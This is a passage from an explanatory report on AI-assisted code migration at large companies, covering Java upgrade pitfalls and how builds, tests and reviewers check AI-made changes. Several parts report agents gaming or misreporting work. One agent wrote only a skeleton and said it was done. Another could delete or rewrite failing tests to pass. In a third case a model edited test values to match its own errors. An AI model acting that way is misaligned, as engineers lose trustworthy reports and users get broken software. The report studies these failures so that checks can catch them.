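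In an early experiment, Bloomberg used a model to sort the repositories into categories. The model sometimes put the same package into different categories on different runs, which made failures hard to trace, so Bloomberg replaced it with a lookup in a precomputed list.

Deterministic code did all the checking throughout. Bloomberg's team had a rule that the model could do more of the writing as the model improved, but none of the checking, because an error that got past the checks could damage hundreds of repositories. The rule is supported by practical experience, which can't show how much each change contributed because Bloomberg changed its models, prompts and checks at the same time and also moved on to harder repositories.

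### Several agents for one migration: TensorFlow to JAX

Google has also given models more to do. In 2025 Nikolov and colleagues advised against having a model plan a migration, because planning was often unnecessary and complicated the system. But the system they described in 2026 for moving neural networks from TensorFlow to JAX has a planner, because a single agent could not handle the largest networks.

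A TensorFlow layer stores its own numbers and updates them in the background, whereas a JAX program has to pass these numbers in and out of its functions explicitly. Functions with the same purpose can also have different defaults. Leaky ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, which defaults to 0.3 in TensorFlow and 0.01 in Flax, the JAX library that Google uses. If the migrated code doesn't set this factor, negative inputs will produce different outputs.

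Nikolov and colleagues' sample code sets this factor correctly but changes the penalty for large weights, which is meant to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. The TensorFlow code applies the penalty to one layer, while the JAX code applies it to every parameter in the network at half the strength. Both versions would run, but training would produce different networks.

Three kinds of agent divide the work. The planner uses the dependencies that Kythe finds to write a list of steps, each with a condition for completion. A step usually adds no more than a few hundred lines. The plan starts with the parts that depend on no other unmigrated code, so the program should build after every step. An orchestrator combines related steps and passes them to a coder, which edits, builds and tests the code. The coder then summarizes its changes, and later coders receive all the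 earlier summaries. Coders tended to stop too early, so when a coder reports that it has finished, the system prompts it once more to check its work against the task.

The agents also receive playbooks, which are text files with instructions. Some cover Google's tools and coding style, and one lists the differences between the two frameworks. Gemini wrote another specifically for YouTube, under an engineer's supervision, based on two YouTube networks that people had migrated by hand.

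Google tested four setups on six other YouTube networks, more than ten times each. Engineers wrote a checklist for every network, and a separate model looked for each item in the migrated code. These are the average shares of items it found, for two networks of each size:

| Size of network | One agent | One agent, all playbooks | Several agents, no YouTube playbook | Several agents, all playbooks |
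|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 63% | 42% | 79% | 89% |
| Medium | 41% | 44% | 63% | 83% |
| Large | 16% | 24% | 37% | 62% |

The playbooks gave the single agent no significant advantage overall. They added about 3,000 lines of text, and the agent often wrote only a skeleton of the network and reported that it was done. The YouTube playbook helped considerably in the setups with a planner and an orchestrator, but these ran three to five times as long. The scores mainly measure whether parts are missing, so a network could have every item on the list and still compute something different.

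The reported speed-up is based on two networks. Engineers had needed about 16 hours to migrate one by hand and about 32 hours for the other. Reviewing and repairing the agents' versions took about 2 and 5 hours respectively, making the process 8 and 6.4 times faster. For small open-source networks, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times. Google had not yet deployed many of the migrated networks, so these figures leave out any time engineers may later spend on subtle errors. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) write in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, on Google's blog, that the system reduces several months of work to a few weeks, but neither network took nearly that long to migrate by hand.

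### Mostly fixed rules: x86 to Arm

Google is adding Arm processors to data centers that long ran on x86 processors. The two use different machine instructions, so a program that runs on both has to be built for each. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) examined 38,156 changes from this migration. About 84% updated build and configuration files, usually by a single line. Only about 1% adapted program code, which engineers had expected to cause most of the trouble.

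Such changes suit a script. Rosie, a Google tool, splits one large scripted change into many small ones and sends them to the owning teams. It produced 84% of the changes in the migration, but only 14% of the changed lines. The share of lines isn't a good measure of effort either, because 19 trivial changes, such as deleting an unused tool, account for almost a third of all lines.

A few programs relied on properties of x86 that their programmers had probably never thought about. Some tests required floating-point results to match to the last digit. One hash function gave different results on x86 and Arm. Concurrent programs could contain errors that did not show up on x86, which keeps memory operations in a stricter order than Arm does. Only 12 changes addressed these concurrency errors. Google had routinely run its tests with tools that detect them, so engineers had already fixed many.

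When builds or tests still fail, Google's CogniPort agent calls one agent to repair builds and another to repair tests. Christopher and colleagues tested it by undoing 245 earlier changes and letting it repair what broke. With a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 30% of cases. Success in this test meant that the build or test passed, so a repair could count even if it was wrong in a way that no test covered. In a December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch*, Ranganathan and Dobson (2025) report a success rate of 73.5% with newer Gemini models. Google has now ported roughly 60,000 packages, twice as many as a year earlier.

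### Repeatability, reach and correcting an error everywhere

The more of the code a model writes, the more irregular the code it can handle, but the harder it is to correct a repeated error:

| Who writes the new code | Same input, same edit? | What it can handle | Correcting an error in many repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script (Rosie, Spotify's older migrations) | Yes | Changes that follow a known pattern | Correct the script and run it again |
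| Templates, from data a model extracts (Bloomberg's C++ migration) | Yes, once the data is extracted | Files in one regular format | Correct the template once, or rerun the extraction |
| A model (Google's IDs, Honk, Bloomberg's Python migration, JAX) | No | Irregular code, often in several languages | Change the prompt, rerun the model and check each result again |

How much scripts can handle depends partly on how much work engineers are willing to put into them. Nikolov and colleagues used Google's toolkit to move 5,359 test files from version 3 of the Java testing library JUnit to version 4 in three months. They considered a purely rule-based approach infeasible because of too many edge cases. About 87% of the model's code was committed unchanged. InfoQ reports that Uber moved more than 75,000 test classes from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5 with OpenRewrite, a rule-based tool. The two upgrades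 involve different changes, so they don't show which method is better, but Uber's example shows that a large number of files doesn't by itself require a model.

Bloomberg found a similar limit for models. A category with 20 or fewer repositories did not justify its own prompt, because handling each additional edge case took more effort than the manual work it saved.

The last column of the table matters most when an error turns up late. Suppose a prompt for the Joda-Time migration fails to mention that an interval excludes its end, so 300 open pull requests contain `Range.closed`. Adding a sentence to the prompt and rerunning the model may correct this, but the new run can also change lines that were right, so somebody has to review all 300 again. If the wrong code looks the same everywhere, a short script that replaces only that expression is safer.

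Engineers can also prevent such errors by making a recurring decision in advance instead of leaving it to the model. In Python, a module's name often differs from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, `PIL` comes from `pillow`, and `yaml` comes from `PyYAML`. A wrong package choice can pass Bloomberg's checks and fail only when the program runs. Bloomberg therefore built one table of these names for all its repositories, so the agent doesn't have to work out each name again and one correction to the table applies to every later migration. Spotify's table of old and new dataset fields served the same purpose.

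A model can also write a script that makes the edits, instead of making each edit itself. Corchero and colleagues mention SPELL, a research tool that uses a model to produce reusable edits for Python library migrations. Engineers could then review one script instead of hundreds of separate results, but the script would still cover only the cases that a person or the model had foreseen.

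## Upgrading Java versions and shared libraries

Google chose when to widen its IDs, but other migrations start because someone else releases a new version of a language or library and eventually stops maintaining the old one. Java 8 came out in 2014, and ten years later Amazon was still moving tens of thousands of applications off Java 8 and 11. An old version of Java can also block other upgrades. Spring Boot, a popular framework for web services, has required Java 17 or later since version 3.0.

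### The steps of an automated upgrade

In a Maven project, the `pom.xml` file specifies the Java version and the libraries. A tool that upgrades a project from Java 8 to 17 first changes the Java version in this file. It then raises the versions of libraries and build plugins that don't work with Java 17, replaces packages and functions that no longer exist, compiles the program, and runs the tests. After each error, it makes another edit, until everything passes or the attempt fails.

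An example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows typical edits. An agent upgraded Spring Boot from version 2.0.5 to 3.5.14 rather than 3.2.12, because a component of 3.2.12 could not read programs compiled for Java 26, the newest Java version in the example. It also changed `javax.validation` to `jakarta.validation` and `javax.security.cert` to `java.security.cert`, and updated the testing libraries.

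Repairs often take several attempts. AWS describes a version of its upgrade tool that divides the work among three agents. One records what earlier attempts achieved. A critic examines progress and reverts the code to an earlier state if it detects a dead end. A debugger then revises the plan, edits files and starts another build.

Amazon researchers have measured how often such upgrades succeed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 open-source projects that run on Java 8 and have tests, and selected 300 for their experiments, with a preference for large ones. An upgrade to Java 17 succeeds if the program builds, its tests pass, and the compiled files carry Java 17's version number. An agent could also make the tests pass by deleting those that fail, so the researchers compare the names of the tests before and after and check that their number has not fallen.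 A stricter measure also requires the latest major version of every library on a list of 240. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Method | Java 17, tests pass | Also latest libraries | Model calls per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (OpenRewrite) | 16.33% | 2.00% | 0 |
| Agent | 71.67% | 15.33% | 34 |
| Agent with instructions to upgrade the libraries | not tested | 45.67% | 49 |
| The same agent with a tool to look up versions | not tested | 53.33% | 59 |
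| A fixed program raises the versions, then an agent repairs the code | not tested | 53.33% | 53 |

The fixed rules were OpenRewrite's ready-made recipe for Java 17, so a company that added rules for its own code would probably get better results. The lookup tool helped because a model's training data doesn't include library versions released after its training. Using a fixed program to raise the versions gave the same success rate with 11% fewer model calls.

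When Liu and colleagues required only that the code compile, the agent's success rate rose from 71.67% to 97.67%. In about a quarter of the projects, the upgraded code compiled but failed the checks on the tests. Other changes between Java versions can go undetected by both the compiler and the tests.

### A date that no longer parses

Instead of specifying a date format, Java programs often request the usual one for a country, which Java looks up in its locale data. Sato and Buckley (2014) explain in *JEP 252*, a proposal for the standard Java development kit (JDK), that Java 8 used locale data created in the 1990s. Java 9 switched to a collection maintained by the Unicode Consortium, which all major operating systems have adopted. The functions kept their names and types, so the compiler doesn't flag the change.

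Suppose that the toy store prints delivery dates for British customers like this:

```java
DateFormat.getDateInstance(DateFormat.MEDIUM, Locale.UK).format(date)
```

The text depends on the Java version. The month of September changed separately, in Java 16, when a newer release of the Unicode data replaced "Sep" with "Sept":

| Store runs on | 15 March 2024 | 15 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Java 8 | 15-Mar-2024 | 15-Sep-2024 |
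| Java 11 | 15 Mar 2024 | 15 Sep 2024 |
| Java 17 | 15 Mar 2024 | 15 Sept 2024 |

A warehouse program reads these dates from a file and splits them at the hyphens to get the day, month and year. When the store moves from Java 8 to 17 in March, the program finds no hyphens and fails. Its programmers make it split at spaces too, and deliveries resume. But the program looks up the month in a list of three-letter abbreviations, so it fails again on the first delivery in September.

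The store's tests may not reveal any of this. A test that prints a date and reads it back passes on every version, because both steps use the same locale data. According to Sato and Buckley, a program in production can likewise store a date as text and read it back in the same session, but it stops with an error if it stored the text on Java 8 and reads it on Java 17.

A test that contains the text `15-Mar-2024` fails after the upgrade. An agent told to make the tests pass can change the store's code to print hyphens again, or change the expected text in the test to `15 Mar 2024`. The second edit breaks the warehouse program but would pass every check in MigrationBench, since the test keeps its name and the number of tests stays the same.

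Sato and Buckley suggest writing the pattern `dd-MMM-yyyy` into the code. This restores the hyphens, but month names still come from the locale data, so Java 17 prints 15-Sept-2024. OpenJDK's *Remove legacy locale data (COMPAT, JRE) from the JDK* lists a report of this problem in a program that could no longer parse its September dates.

For years, companies could also restore the old data with a startup option. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, Java 23 removed the data, and the option no longer has any effect. The formats keep changing. nipafx's *JDK 20-23* explains that Java 23 accepts more kinds of spaces in dates, mainly because an update in Java 20 had caused parsing problems. OpenJDK's *Update CLDR to Version 46.0* warns that Java 24 adds a comma to some British date formats.

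The Java specification doesn't require any particular locale data, so a program that parses these dates relies on unspecified behavior. Sato and Buckley assumed that the change would break only a small percentage of applications. They rewrote their proposal in 2024, seven years after Java 9 came out, because the original had not given developers enough guidance.

### Blocked reflection and a new text encoding

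A Java program can look up classes and fields by name while it runs, a technique called reflection. The compiler can't check these lookups because the name may be ordinary text. Many libraries used reflection to reach internal parts of the JDK that its developers never meant for outside use. *JEP 403* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021) describes how Java gradually stopped this. Versions 9 to 15 allowed it and printed a warning the first time. Version 16 blocked it unless the user set an option, and version 17 disabled the option.

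In one of their examples, a program uses reflection to read a private field of `KeyStore`, the class that holds cryptographic keys. On Java 17 the program still compiles, but it stops with an error when it reaches that line. If the line is in a rarely used part of the program, this may happen long after the upgrade. The application's programmers may not know they depend on such reflection, because it is often inside a library. Some maintainers had told their users they could safely ignore the warnings. A newer version of the library usually solves the problem, which is one reason to upgrade libraries along with Java.

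The third change affects upgrades that go beyond Java 17. Text files store characters as bytes, and a program has to know which encoding a file uses. If the program doesn't specify one, Java 17 and earlier use a default that depends on the operating system and the user's language. In *JEP 400*, Bateman and Sato (2017) proposed making UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web, the default on all systems from Java 18.

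On a Windows computer in Western Europe, for example, Java 17 would store the é in "Café" as a single byte. UTF-8 uses two bytes for this letter, so Java 18 would read the word as "Caf�" and continue without an error. If the program then saves the file, the original letter is lost. Bateman and Sato expected the change to affect mainly Windows users in Asia. Most Macs and many Linux systems already used UTF-8, and many companies had set it explicitly on their servers.

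This change differs from the other two because Java's documentation had described the old behavior. *JEP proposed to target JDK 18*, a 2021 email by Bateman, quotes Simon Nash, the developer of a large application that exchanges files with other programs on the same computer. Nash had specified UTF-8 wherever it was right and deliberately left the encoding unspecified wherever a file had to use the computer's own encoding.

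Engineers can try out all three changes before they upgrade, using startup options on their current Java:

| Change | First version | Option to try it on an older version | Way to restore the old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locale data, including date formats | 9 | `-Djava.locale.providers=CLDR,JRE` on Java 8 | `-Djava.locale.providers=COMPAT`, up to Java 22 |
| Reflection into the JDK blocked | 16, without a general opt-out from 17 | `--illegal-access=deny` on Java 11 | `--add-opens`, for individual packages |
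| UTF-8 as the default encoding | 18 | `-Dfile.encoding=UTF-8` on Java 8 to 17 | `-Dfile.encoding=COMPAT` |

With these options, engineers can test one change at a time on an otherwise unchanged program. They still have to run the right parts of the program with realistic data. The first option also can't reveal the change from "Sep" to "Sept", because Java 8 contains an older release of the Unicode data.

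### Amazon's upgrades to Java 17

In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, published results from Amazon Q Developer, the company's coding assistant. Jassy wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that upgrading an application to Java 17 had typically taken 50 developer-days and now took a few hours. Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, saving 4,500 developer-years by its own estimate. Its developers had shipped 79% of the automatically generated code reviews without changes. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* adds that the faster Java version saves $260 million a year.

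Digiday's *How Amazon’s generative AI tool for developers is saving 4,500 years* reports the number of applications as 30,000, a figure from Amazon's earnings call. At 50 days each, upgrading them by hand would take 1.5 million developer-days. A customer's estimate on an AWS product page equates 2,876 developer-days with 11 developer-years, or about 261 days per year. At that rate, the manual work would take about 5,700 years. The claimed 4,500 years works out to 39 days per application, so Amazon's figures are roughly consistent.

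The result depends almost entirely on how long a manual upgrade takes, and other estimates are much lower. When AWS introduced the upgrade tool, it put the manual work at two to three days per application. Digiday gives up to two days. AWS also describes a financial company that saved 42% of the time, or 24 hours per application, which implies about 57 hours of manual work. Applied to 30,000 applications, these estimates give very different totals:

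| Basis | Manual work per application | Total for 30,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Jassy | 50 days | 5,700 years |
| Financial company | about 7 days | 800 years |
| AWS at the tool's introduction | 2–3 days | 230–345 years |
| Digiday | up to 2 days | up to 230 years |

Some of this difference is probably real, because applications vary a lot. When AWS introduced the tool, it reported that five people had upgraded 1,000 applications in two days. AWS later explained that the team had carefully chosen these applications, each of which had fewer than ten dependencies. The financial company spent about three weeks preparing for its two-day workshop, partly to upgrade internal libraries that the tool might not handle.

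Amazon estimated how long manual upgrades would have taken by counting the libraries it had migrated and assuming a developer would have needed at least a day for each, rather than by timing manual upgrades. AWS calls this conservative, but raising a version number can take minutes if nothing breaks. Amazon also doesn't say whether it counted a library again for every application that uses it. If it did, the estimate doesn't account for developers reusing what they learned from the first upgrade.

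The $260 million has a firmer basis because Amazon derived it from the number of servers it could remove. It comes to almost $8,700 per application per year. But these savings come from Java 17, and a manual upgrade would have brought them too, but later.

The 79% figure measures how often developers accepted a proposed change without editing it, not how many upgraded applications behaved differently afterwards. Amazon published no figures for applications that the tool failed to upgrade, changes that teams rolled back, or errors in production. MigrationBench, by Amazon researchers, reports failure rates, but only for open-source projects, and it doesn't track what happens after the tests pass.

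AWS has since started to retire the product. Its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* scheduled new sign-ups to end on May 15, 2026 and support for the code-editor plugins and paid subscriptions to end on April 30, 2027. The announcement directs developers to Kiro, a newer coding tool. According to Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer*, the Java upgrades move to a separate service, AWS Transform.

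Amazon's newer figures mostly concern customers of that service. AWS's *Customers can accelerate the reduction of their legacy tech debt* (2025) announced a version that customers can adapt to any language or library. The service's product page gives a success rate of "up to 85%" for ready-made upgrades such as Java, without defining success. It also quotes the retailer Coupang, where five developers upgraded more than 70 Java applications in two months. If they worked on this full time, each application took about three developer-days, well above the few hours that Jassy reported. Coupang's developers also had to adapt configurations and add missing dependencies.

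In June 2026, AWS released a preview of a service that continuously looks for outdated code and upgrades it (AWS, 2026). Constellation Research's *AWS sics Transform on technology debt* reports that the service is based on Amazon's internal developer tools. Companies using it would make many small upgrades instead of one large one every few years. When a small upgrade causes a failure, there are fewer changes to investigate, but somebody has to check for silent failures more often.

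### Spotify's three-day Java migration

In a talk at Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, Spotify's Niklas Gustavsson said the company's latest Java migration across its backend services took three days. A single engineer can now use Fleet Management and the agent Honk to run a migration that used to take hundreds of teams weeks or months.

The three days are elapsed time, whereas Amazon's 50 days are the work on one application, so the figures aren't comparable. Spotify didn't publish the Java versions, the number of services or a failure rate. Upgrading from Java 17 to 21 would probably be much easier than upgrading from Java 8, because the older libraries and the reflection would already be gone. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own benchmark, which covers only direct upgrades from Java 8.

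Spotify's backend services are also very similar to one another, and automatic code checks alert the agent when it uses a pattern the company discourages. Both make a fast migration more plausible. Spotify merges the vast majority of Fleet Management's changes without human review. If it did so for this migration too, its tests and builds were the main protection against silent changes.

### What a version number promises

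Upgrading a library raises the same problem on a smaller scale, but far more often. Many libraries use semantic versioning, which gives each version three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The maintainers raise the first number when a change may break dependents, the second when they add compatible features, and the third when they only correct errors. A company can then install 2.4.2 with little thought and plan more time for 3.0.0.

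This promise covers only the interface that the maintainers have declared public, and it depends on their judgment of what counts as a breaking change. Go 1.6, whose number suggests compatibility with 1.5, introduced a faster sort that changed the order of equal items. Fixing a bug can also break a program that relies on the bug.

Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot watch for new library versions. When one appears, the bot raises the version number in the project's list of dependencies and opens a pull request, and the project's tests run. If the new version has renamed a function, the build fails and a developer must fix the calls. A model can take over this step, as in the MigrationBench setup, where a fixed program raised the versions and an agent repaired what broke. If the tests pass, there is no error message to act on, and some projects merge the change automatically.

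#### How much the dependents' tests exercise

The safety of such an upgrade depends on whether the project's tests use the library as the program does. Many projects have few tests or none. Liu and colleagues found 9,916 otherwise suitable Java projects for their benchmark but excluded 4,814 that had no unit tests. The remaining 5,102 had a median of two test cases. They note that if no test executes a line, passing the tests shows only that the line compiles.

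Even a test that runs the line calling a library can miss a change in the library's behavior, because coverage counts the dependent's lines and such changes often affect only certain inputs. For example, a test that prints a March date covers the line that formats dates, but it can't detect that the abbreviation for September has changed.

### Replacing one library with another

Developers sometimes replace a library altogether, for example because nobody maintains it anymore. In *MigrateLib*, Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this for Python. They first had three models redo 314 real migrations from open-source projects and compared the results with the developers' own edits. The best model, GPT-4o from 2024, migrated 57% of the projects correctly.

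An earlier paper by the same team, *Using LLMs for Library Migration* (2025), reports that GPT-4o got 94% of the individual changes right. The two results are consistent because a migration contains about nine changes on average, and one wrong change makes the whole migration wrong. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all nine right would be 0.94⁹, or 57%. The exact match is partly luck, since migrations vary in size, but the calculation explains why a model that rarely makes a mistake still fails on many large migrations.

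One project moved from `requests` to `aiohttp`, two libraries for sending web requests. In one place, the model replaced `post`, which sends data, with `get`, which fetches it. Both functions exist, so Python accepts the code. Also, `requests` makes a program wait for each response, while `aiohttp` lets it do other work in the meantime. Python requires a function that works this way to be marked `async`, and the functions that call it then have to change too, including those in other files.

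MigrateLib combines a language model with ordinary program analysis. It finds the files that use the old library, partly by recording which functions call each other while the tests run. The model rewrites these files, and the tool compares the test results from before and after the rewrite. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tool restores any code the model left out, marks the callers of `async` functions, and runs the tests again.

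Islam and colleagues tried it on 717 migrations in 175 projects whose tests covered more than 80% of the code. In 32% of the migrations, every test that had passed before still passed afterwards. The researchers then tried to finish a sample of 43 of the other 484 by hand. They succeeded with 24, and in these the manual edits made up only 27% of the required changes.

The result is lower than in the first experiment, but the tasks were different. The first experiment used migrations that developers had carried out, whereas in the second the researchers chose the replacement themselves, without evidence that it could do everything the project needed. The 32% is also more credible than the same figure would be for typical code, because these projects were well tested and a project with only a couple of tests would pass far more easily.

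### Giving the model the library's diff

A model's training data may cover a popular library but not the version released last month. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore include a diff between the library's old and new versions in the prompt. The diff is usually much shorter than the library's full code, and it includes changes the maintainers didn't think worth mentioning in the release notes.

They compared three prompts on three Python projects. One contained only the library's name and version numbers, another included the new version's code, and the third included the diff. With GPT-4o, the diff consistently led to more of the required edits and fewer unnecessary ones. The advantage was smallest for an application built on LangChain, a popular library for programs that use language models. The prompt with only the name and versions did best in that project's tests, probably because GPT-4o's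 training had already covered LangChain well.

None of the prompts produced working software reliably. Even the best combination of model and prompt passed only 2.2 tests on average, and the typhoid simulation alone has nine. This measure is harsh, because one syntax error anywhere in a project made all its tests fail. For the simulation, the researchers also compared the edits with a finished migration. Of 220 required changes, 47% matched it exactly after one run and 59% after three or four. This comparison is strict because a different comment counted as an error, but also generous because the maintainers had used the same tool to produce the finished migration.

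The typhoid simulation also shows that a diff may not contain enough information to update code correctly. Version 2.0 of its library, Starsim, came out three months after version 1.0 and changed how the library handles time. Parameters that used to be plain numbers now needed a unit. The model can learn from the diff that a rate of 0.1 has to become a rate per day or per year, but the right choice depends on what the simulation's programmers meant. Code with the wrong unit would still compile and run, but the simulated epidemic would spread at the wrong speed.

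## Builds, tests and model reviewers as checks

Few programs come with a full description of what they do, so engineers judge a migration by the checks they already have. If the new version builds and passes the tests, they treat its behavior as unchanged. In practice, the tests define the behavior to preserve, although most of the people who wrote them only wanted to catch mistakes in everyday changes. Errors the tests don't cover can go unnoticed. For example, a simulated epidemic that spreads at the wrong speed looks plausible unless somebody has recorded the right speed.

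### Google's six validations

Google's system for migrating IDs runs six checks on each file the model has edited. Ziftci and colleagues list them from least to most resource-intensive. If a version fails one check, the system skips the rest, so it doesn't start a build for a file that isn't valid code.

| Check | What the system rejects |
|---|---|
| 1. Completion | No usable answer from the model, for example because its server was down or the file was too long |
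| 2. Whitespace | A version that differs from the original only in spacing |
| 3. Syntax tree | A file that a parser can't read, or one with the same syntax tree as before |
| 4. Necessity | A change that the model calls unnecessary when it compares the two versions |
| 5. Build | A file that breaks compilation |
| 6. Tests | A file that makes regression tests fail |

Suppose the model widens the variables in the toy store but leaves the badge's shift at 31. The new version is valid Java and differs from the old one, so it passes the first three checks. It should also pass the fourth, which covers only whether an edit was needed, because the store did need wider variables. The new version also compiles. Only the sixth check runs the program, so only a test can expose the missing badge.

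A build mainly catches missing functions and mismatched types, but many changes that break dependents cause neither. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in which Kong and colleagues found that 68.1% of the breaking changes package maintainers had marked were changes in behavior.

Ziftci and colleagues don't report how many versions each check rejected. Their system chose at random among the versions that passed, but Google's shared toolkit can rank them. Nikolov and colleagues say a good approach is to give the toolkit a few examples of the expected edit and choose the version closest to them, using either a text comparison or a model to find it.

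### Failing tests and stored outputs

The sixth check also held back good changes. Some of Google's test suites were already failing for reasons unrelated to the migration. The system couldn't separate these failures from new ones, so it didn't pass the edits on for review. Developers had to ask the owning teams to repair their tests first. MigrateLib, the tool for replacing Python libraries, avoids this problem by looking only for tests that passed before the migration and fail after it, but a test that was already failing offers no protection if it still fails afterward.

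Google also had trouble with tests that compare a program's output with a copy saved in the repository, which Google calls a golden. A golden for the toy store might contain the complete web page for the toy with ID 1. If the model changes this ID to 10,000,000,001, the links on the page change too, and the test fails even though the code is correct. A developer then has to run a tool that saves the new page as the golden. The migration system couldn't run such tools, so developers had to update these files themselves.

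Updating a golden is risky because the tool saves whatever the program now produces. If the badge has disappeared from the page, the new golden has no badge, and the test passes from then on. A developer has to compare the old and new pages and decide which differences are expected from the migration.

Goldens often accompany characterization tests, which record what a program does now, whether or not anybody intended it. Michael Feathers coined the term. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, demonstrates the method on a function called `formatText`, which seems to remove HTML tags from text. The programmer starts with a test named `x` and a deliberately meaningless expected value:

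```java
assertEquals(null, Pattern.formatText("plain text"));
```

The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned `plain text`. The programmer copies this result into the test, which now passes, and renames the test more clearly. A second test records that the function returns an empty string for the input `<>`. Other inputs give stranger results. For `a < b`, the function returns only `a` and a space, because it deletes everything after an opening bracket if no slash or closing bracket follows.

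This last result looks like a bug, but Feathers recommends keeping such a test until someone establishes that the behavior is wrong. In his view, a system in production "becomes its own specification". Early in his career, he fixed a bug and users complained because they had relied on the old behavior.

Characterization tests suit migrations because they can capture undocumented behavior. They also take little thought to write, since the expected values come from running the program. The programmer still has to choose the inputs, and someone who tries only `plain text` and `<>` will not discover what happens to `a < b`.

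### The inputs nobody chose

Many tests never run the code that is about to change. Programmers often replace a library with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, so that a test runs quickly and checks only their own code. If a test of the toy store's delivery page uses a mock that always returns `15-Mar-2024`, the test will pass on every version of Java. Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) point out in *BreakGuard* that the library's own tests don't fill this gap, because they don't cover all the ways other programs use the library.

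Raj and colleagues had language models write the missing tests. Their tool finds every method in a Java project that calls a given library and asks a model to write tests for it without mocks. It then runs the tests with the old and new versions of the library. A test that passes with the old version and fails with the new one reveals a breaking change. They tried this on 89 upgrades known to break a project, and the best setup detected 27 of them, or 30.3%.

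Most of these were crashes, which fail any test that reaches them, whereas a changed result fails a test only if the test compares that result. The researchers selected only upgrades that had made existing tests fail, so the 30.3% doesn't show how well the tool would do on breaks that a project's tests miss. The models were also fairly old, among them GPT-4o from 2024.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much the choice of test inputs matters. They built 73 repair tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. For example, Python's `sum` function has added decimal numbers more accurately since version 3.12. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, which can break a program that compares the result with totals it stored under an older version. A test that adds 0.5 and 0.25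 can't detect the change because it gets 0.75 on both versions.

For each task, Chen and colleagues assembled every possible repair from a menu of code fragments. They ran all of them on hidden inputs to find out which were wrong, and then applied the kind of check a company might use before a release. They report these average shares of wrong repairs that passed:

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs that passed |
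|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs and one that the researchers derived from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs and up to three that a model derived from the release note | 7.0% |
| The same, but only those for which the model said the old result still mattered | 15.7% |

One well-chosen input therefore made a large difference, and a cheap model could find such inputs almost as well as the researchers. The last row shows that the model was better at suggesting where behavior might differ than at deciding which behavior to preserve. It often proposed an input that would have exposed an error but then labeled it as one where the old result no longer mattered.

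The exact percentages depend on which wrong repairs the menu was designed to produce. In a later experiment, models wrote complete programs instead. Among the wrong programs that ran without an error, the additional input reduced the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, so its figures are less certain, but they suggest a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch.

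All 60 changes appear in release notes, which showed the researchers and the model where to look. Release notes don't cover unstated behavior, such as the order of Cloudflare's aliases, which Cloudflare had no test for.

Other teams' tests can supply inputs that a change's author would not have chosen. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that running the tests of many dependents finds the first change in behavior much sooner than running one dependent's tests. Google similarly runs the owning teams' regression tests on each ID change.

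### When the tests change with the code

Google prompts the model to rewrite the tests too in the ID migration. For example, the model should change the toy ID 120 in a test to 10,000,000,120. This makes the tests a less reliable record of the old behavior, because the same model edits both the program and the test values meant to expose its mistakes.

Leaving the tests alone would not be enough, though. The old tests use only IDs that fit into 32 bits, since no others existed. Suppose one function still converts the ID to 32 bits before it looks up a toy. With the ID 120, the conversion changes nothing and the test passes. With 10,000,000,120, the conversion drops the upper 32 bits and leaves 1,410,065,528, so the function looks for the wrong toy. Checking that the migration makes large IDs work therefore requires a test with a large ID.

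The new tests can miss errors that the old ones would have caught. Imagine that the store prints each ID on a label and fills it up with zeros to at least ten digits. The model simplifies this line while widening the ID, and the zeros disappear:

| Toy ID | Label before the migration | Label after the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0000000120 | 120 |
| 10,000,000,120 | does not fit | 10000000120 |

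A test that expects `0000000120` would fail, but the model has replaced the ID in this test with the large one and updated the expected label to match. The large ID has eleven digits and needs no leading zeros, so the test passes. All the toys already in the store still have short IDs, and a scanner that reads exactly ten digits will reject their new labels.

Keeping the old test and adding another with a large ID is safer. Nikolov and colleagues print one version of Google's prompt that allows the model to add test values "if necessary", but its main instruction is still to use large ones. Engineers can also run the old tests on the new code before anyone edits the tests. Many Java tests would still compile, because Java accepts a small whole number wherever a program expects a 64-bit one.

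Google also relies on people to catch errors. One of the three developers running the migration inspected each change before sending it to the code's owners. In total, 306 reviewers from 149 teams examined the 595 changes. According to Nikolov and colleagues, people also add tests when no existing test covers the changed lines. Reviewers can see that an expected value has changed, but in the label example, the change from `0000000120` to `10000000120` looks exactly like what the migration requires.

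### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify worries about three ways its agent Honk can fail. If Honk produces no pull request, an engineer can make the change by hand. If it opens one that fails the automated tests, an engineer has to decide whether to repair half-broken code. Spotify considers the most serious failure to be a change that passes every test but does the wrong thing. Such errors are hard to spot when one migration affects thousands of components.

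To reduce these failures, Spotify wrote small programs called verifiers, which format, build and test the code. Each one starts automatically for a certain kind of project. The Maven verifier, for example, runs if the repository contains a `pom.xml` file. Honk can start all the relevant verifiers with a single tool, without having to identify the project's build system.

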